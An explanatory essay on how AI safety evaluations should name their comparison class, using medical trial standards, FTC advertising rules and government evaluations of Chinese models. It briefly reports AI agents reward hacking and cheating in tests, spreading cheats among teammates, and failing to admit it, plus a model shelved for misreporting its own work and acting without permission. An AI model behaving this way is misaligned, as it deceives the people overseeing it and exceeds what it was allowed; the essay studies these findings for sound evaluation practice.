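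Such rates also may not carry over to agents that work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if that cheat had been accepted.

Britain's AI Security Institute studied cheating by models in its own cybersecurity tests and found that they often failed to acknowledge it when asked. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Chance could easily explain the small rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The headline's finding that every model cheated doesn't depend on how the models rank. A regulator who allowed no cheating in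 such tests would fail all four without ranking them.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to that kind of judgement. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Ray (2026) quotes the company's explanation in the title, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) gives more detail from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said that the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely and was worse than its predecessor in two areas: it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

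Jain's first reason is a comparison, but the second isn't. The second would add nothing if OpenAI required only that a model be no worse than the last one. OpenAI had earlier released GPT-5.6 Sol despite forecasting a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, because it judged the new rate low enough. So it seems a model can get worse and still pass, at least in that area, and OpenAI was probably also asking how much deception and overreach it could accept.

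OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports the claim that the model fell short of the company's own standards. It doesn't show that the model was worse than other companies' models, or that the models OpenAI does release are safe by anyone else's standards. If GPT-6.1 Astra had cheated in 3% of Gray Swan's runs, it would have ranked above Claude Fable 5.2, but OpenAI could still have been right to shelve it.

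## How should an evaluation report state its comparison class?

Medical schools teach doctors to state the comparison in the question. In the PICO scheme, a clinical question has four parts: patients, intervention, comparison and outcome. "Does this blood-pressure drug work?" becomes "In adults over 60, does this drug prevent more strokes over five years than the standard drug?" The answer to the second could be no even if the drug is much better than a placebo.

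Medical researchers follow similar rules when they report trials. CONSORT, a checklist that leading medical journals expect reports of randomised trials to follow, requires researchers to describe both the treatment and the comparator in enough detail for others to repeat the trial, and to give the size of the difference and its precision. SPIRIT, a companion checklist for trial plans, requires them to explain, before they know the result, why they chose the comparator.

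That explanation matters because a company can choose a comparison that flatters its product. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the trials that a drug company sponsored, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. They called their paper *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. One possible cause was the dose of the rival drug, so a reader needs to know the rival's dose as well as its name. A rival AI model is at a similar disadvantage if it gets too little computing time.

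### Bathroom tiles and a robot lawyer

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies a similar idea to advertising. In its 2012 Green Guides, which explain how it judges environmental claims, the FTC tells advertisers to make comparisons clear and have evidence for them. In one of the guides' examples, a company advertises glass bathroom tiles with "20% more recycled content". Customers could take this to mean more than in the company's previous tiles or more than in competitors' tiles. The company needs evidence for both readings, or it should say which one it means.

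In the earlier invented example, a new model gave harmful replies to 2% of prompts, compared with 5% for its predecessor and 1% for a rival. If the developer advertised it as "60% safer", the claim would be true in comparison with the predecessor but false in comparison with the rival. The claim could pass the FTC's test without naming either model if the new model were 60% safer than both.

Two more of the FTC's examples would apply to AI companies if the FTC judged their claims in the same way. In the first, a company truthfully says that its nappy liner has "the most recycled content". The FTC thinks customers will also conclude that the liner contains a lot of recycled material, so having the most isn't enough. By that reasoning, "our most aligned model" implies that the model is well aligned. In the second, a company says its packaging makes less waste than the leading brand's, based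 on a calculation from several years ago. The company needs evidence that the comparison is still accurate.

The FTC has already treated one AI advertisement as a hidden comparison. In September 2024 it accused the company DoNotPay of deceiving customers by selling a subscription to "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired any lawyers. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 without admitting liability. The final order, from 2025, forbids it to advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. "Robot lawyer" contains no "than" or "as good as", but the FTC reasonably assumed that customers would hear a comparison. (A company that did run the test would still have to decide which lawyers to recruit.)

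### Comparisons in the STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the closest equivalent of CONSORT for dangerous abilities in AI. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The criteria cover only the quality of the reporting, so a report on a dangerous model could meet all of them.

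If the developer uses a human baseline, it must report how many people took part, their qualifications, their scores, how long they had and what resources they could use. For full credit, it must also explain how it recruited and motivated them, how uncertain their scores are, and how their test differed from the model's. Much of this matches Wei's checklist for human baselines. All of this information must be in the report itself, even if the baseline is already published elsewhere.

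McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criteria with an imaginary model that scores 47.3% (95% interval: 42.1% to 52.5%) and imaginary experts who score 62% (51.7% to 72.3%). If both took the same test, a reader might notice that the intervals overlap and conclude that chance could explain the gap. But the uncertainty of a difference is smaller than the two separate uncertainties added together:

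margin of the difference = √(5.2² + 10.3²) ≈ 11.5 points

The experts lead by 14.7 points, give or take 11.5, so they are probably better. If a report gives only the two scores, readers have to work this out themselves.

A developer without a human baseline must explain why it lacks one. Recruiting experts may be illegal, dangerous or too expensive, or the comparison may be uninformative because weaker models already score far above experts. The developer must also give readers another way to interpret the score. If its model isn't among the most advanced, it can show that a leading model scores higher. It can also ask experts which scores would worry them. For full credit, it must justify the substitute and describe the main uncertainties.

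McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models only with other models can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which a worrying level of ability goes unnoticed because the comparison models keep getting more capable too. They prefer human baselines partly because people's abilities change more slowly. They also write that nobody can interpret a score of 60% in isolation. A fixed limit set by experts can take the place of a comparator, as in their sample text, where eight biosecurity experts agree that any score above 65% is highly concerning.

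### With safeguards or without them

A named comparator is of little use if readers don't know which version of each model the developer tested. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) for testing every model both with and without its safeguards. The test without safeguards estimates what attackers could do if they bypassed the safeguards or stole the model, and the test with safeguards shows how well they work. A model that refuses every dangerous request might be acceptable as an online service but not as a free download, since people who download it can remove the refusals.

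Some companies have left out details that readers need to interpret their safety claims. Meta wrote that it had not detected "meaningful uplift" for malicious users of Llama 3.1, but didn't make clear whether it had tested the model with safeguards. Google wrote that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than previous models, but gave no refusal rates. Google's claim has a comparator and a direction, but readers can't tell whether refusals rose from 10% to 11% or from 10% to 90%.

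### Official guidance in 2026

In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on draft voluntary practices for testing language models with automated benchmarks. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists the aims as validity, transparency and reproducibility. In February, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) published a NIST report on statistical methods for estimating how uncertain a benchmark result is and how difficult each question is. They tested the methods on 22 models and three benchmarks, and NIST found that the methods were in many cases more precise than current techniques.

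In July, an international network of government AI testing bodies published guidance on automated evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). The guidance doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards or the interpretation of results, which is where a comparison class usually enters. An evaluator could therefore follow it closely and still publish a number that readers can't interpret.

Uplift is by definition a difference from a control group, so guidance on evaluating it has to address the comparison class. On November 24, NIST published a draft of such guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until February 22, 2027. The final version could help most by explaining when the control group should have older AI models (a post-AI baseline) and when it should have no AI (a pre-AI baseline).

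### A template for a safety claim

The table combines these rules into seven fields.

| Field | What the developer reports | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exact version, and which safeguards were on | McCaslin and colleagues, Bowen and colleagues |
| Situations | Number and type of prompts or tasks, and how the developer chose them | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Measure | What counts as a failure, and who or what graded it | McCaslin and colleagues |
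| Comparator | Name, version and settings, and why the developer chose it | CONSORT, SPIRIT |
| Date of the baseline | When someone last measured the comparator | Green Guides |
| Difference | Size and direction, with an interval | CONSORT |
| Fixed limit | The number, and whether the developer set it before testing | McCaslin and colleagues |

Suppose the developer in the invented example wants to announce that "the model is safe". With the template filled in, and a few details added, the sentence becomes:

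> On November 2, 2026, we tested the release version of our new model and our previous model, which most customers now use, on the same 1,000 prompts, of which 900 were everyday questions and 100 were attempts to trick the model. Both models had their content filters on. The new model gave harmful replies to 2.0% of the prompts and the previous model to 5.0%, a difference of 3.0 percentage points (95% interval: 1.4 to 4.6). Before testing, we set a limit of 0.1%, which the new model exceeds.

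A full report would also state who graded the replies and by what rules. The new version is already much less useful for marketing, because calling the model safe would contradict its last sentence. The developer can still say that the model is safer than the one it replaces.

The rival's lead could be due to chance. The new model's rate is 1.0 percentage point higher, but with 1,000 prompts per model, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to 2.1 points.

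A developer who claims only that a model meets a fixed limit can leave the comparator, its date and the difference blank. A developer who has set no limit should say so, because readers might otherwise assume that the better of two models is good enough.

### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compares Chinese models with American ones. It published its first report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind US models "in performance, cost, security and adoption". According to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*, the report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

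The claim about cost had a much narrower basis than "US models" suggests. CAISI compared DeepSeek V3.1 with one smaller American model, which cost about 35% less for similar results, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The result had largely reversed seven months later, when CAISI (2026) found that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Repeating the 2025 headline without its date will mislead people about cost.

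The next table applies the template to the V4 Pro evaluation and to a later one, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a model from another Chinese company.

| Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version and settings given, but not whether the American models' safeguards were on | Version, settings and safeguards given for each type of test |
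| Situations | Nine benchmarks in five subjects | Nine benchmarks, plus tests of safeguards and of resistance to hijacking |
| Measure | Mostly the share of tasks solved, and a combined rating | The same, plus the share of harmful requests answered |
| Comparator | Named, with a reason for the one used to compare costs | Named, with little explanation of each choice |
| Date of the baseline | Approximate ages of the closest American models | Release months of the closest American models |
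| Difference | Intervals for the ratings, but not for the lag in months | Margins of error for most scores |
| Fixed limit | None | None |

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it was only about two months behind. Both figures compare the same models but use different benchmarks, so naming only the models would not have told a reader which figure to expect. CAISI has the stronger case, because it committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that developers couldn't have trained on. However, one of its charts shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro was behind.

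The GLM-5.2 report is a better example for safety claims. CAISI measured the American models' abilities with external safeguards, such as filters, turned off, and tested safeguards on the public versions. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models. It never refused during ten tasks that involved developing software attacks. CAISI also warned that people who run GLM-5.2 themselves can remove its refusals, so CAISI's results are only a minimum estimate of possible misuse.

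Neither report has a fixed limit, so neither could show that a model is safe enough. Omitting one is reasonable in a report meant to compare countries' progress, and CAISI doesn't call either model safe.

A third evaluation shows how a finding can matter without any comparator. British and American testers had Kimi K3, another Chinese model, attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that it reached step 17 on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5. The written findings don't name those models, so their average is hard for others to check. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it had initial access. The owner of such a network has reason to worry about that even if the American models are far better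 at such attacks.

### The price of a full comparison

Adding a comparison can take only five words, as in "than our previous bathroom tiles". The full claim above takes nearly 90, too many for a headline, but a developer can put the comparator and any limit in the headline and the other fields in a table. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough.

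Comparisons also go out of date, sometimes when the models haven't changed. On a benchmark for developing software attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points. About two weeks later, UK AISI / CAISI scored it at 24% on the same benchmark. A difference in settings might explain the change, but neither report gives a reason. If Kimi K3's developer had compared the model's 32% with the older figure, the lead would have been 10.6 points instead of 8. Retesting the comparator alongside the new model avoids the problem. Where this is impractical, evaluators can at least warn readers, as CAISI did when it added questions to a censorship test and noted that the new scores were not directly comparable with its earlier ones.

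Confidential data are harder to deal with. CAISI could test American models with their external safeguards off, but a company can normally test only the public version of a rival's model. If it compares that version with its own model without safeguards, or the reverse, the result is weak evidence of which company's protections are better. One solution is for an independent body to test both. McCaslin and colleagues similarly suggest that a developer can leave dangerous details out of its public report if it shares them with an independent body that confirms this in the report.

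### Choosing comparators in advance

A developer that can choose any comparator may choose a weak one. Using several comparators makes this harder, as long as the developer publishes every result. Suppose it tests its model against ten equally safe rivals. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant lead for the new model, there is a 22% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.975¹⁰). Publishing only that comparison would mislead readers, who would give it little weight if they saw all ten.

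Registering the comparator before the test prevents a developer from picking one after seeing the results. This works less well for AI models than for new drugs, because rivals' scores are often public before the test begins. A developer can use those scores to find a weak rival, register the comparison and then truthfully report that it followed its plan.

A rule for choosing the comparator leaves less room for this. Britain's AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for its tests of open models because each was a candidate for the best open model for cyberattacks when it came out. To choose a comparator for V4 Pro's costs, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text by which companies charge), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The two models are reasonably matched in ability, since their ratings differ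 by 51 points, with a margin of about 54. But the rule may have excluded models that cost more per token but use fewer tokens, which could have been cheaper for a whole task.

A rule can also produce an outdated choice if a better rival comes out between the plan and the report. The developer can then keep the original comparison and add the new rival, labeled as a late addition.

Registering a plan doesn't help much unless someone checks the report against it. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals that endorsed CONSORT, and found that 58 had departed from their planned outcomes badly enough to need a correction letter. AI developers that register their plans privately would be even harder to check. Under STREAM, a developer can register its interpretation of possible results either publicly or with a credible outside body. If it chooses the outside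 body, that body should publish whether the developer kept to the plan.
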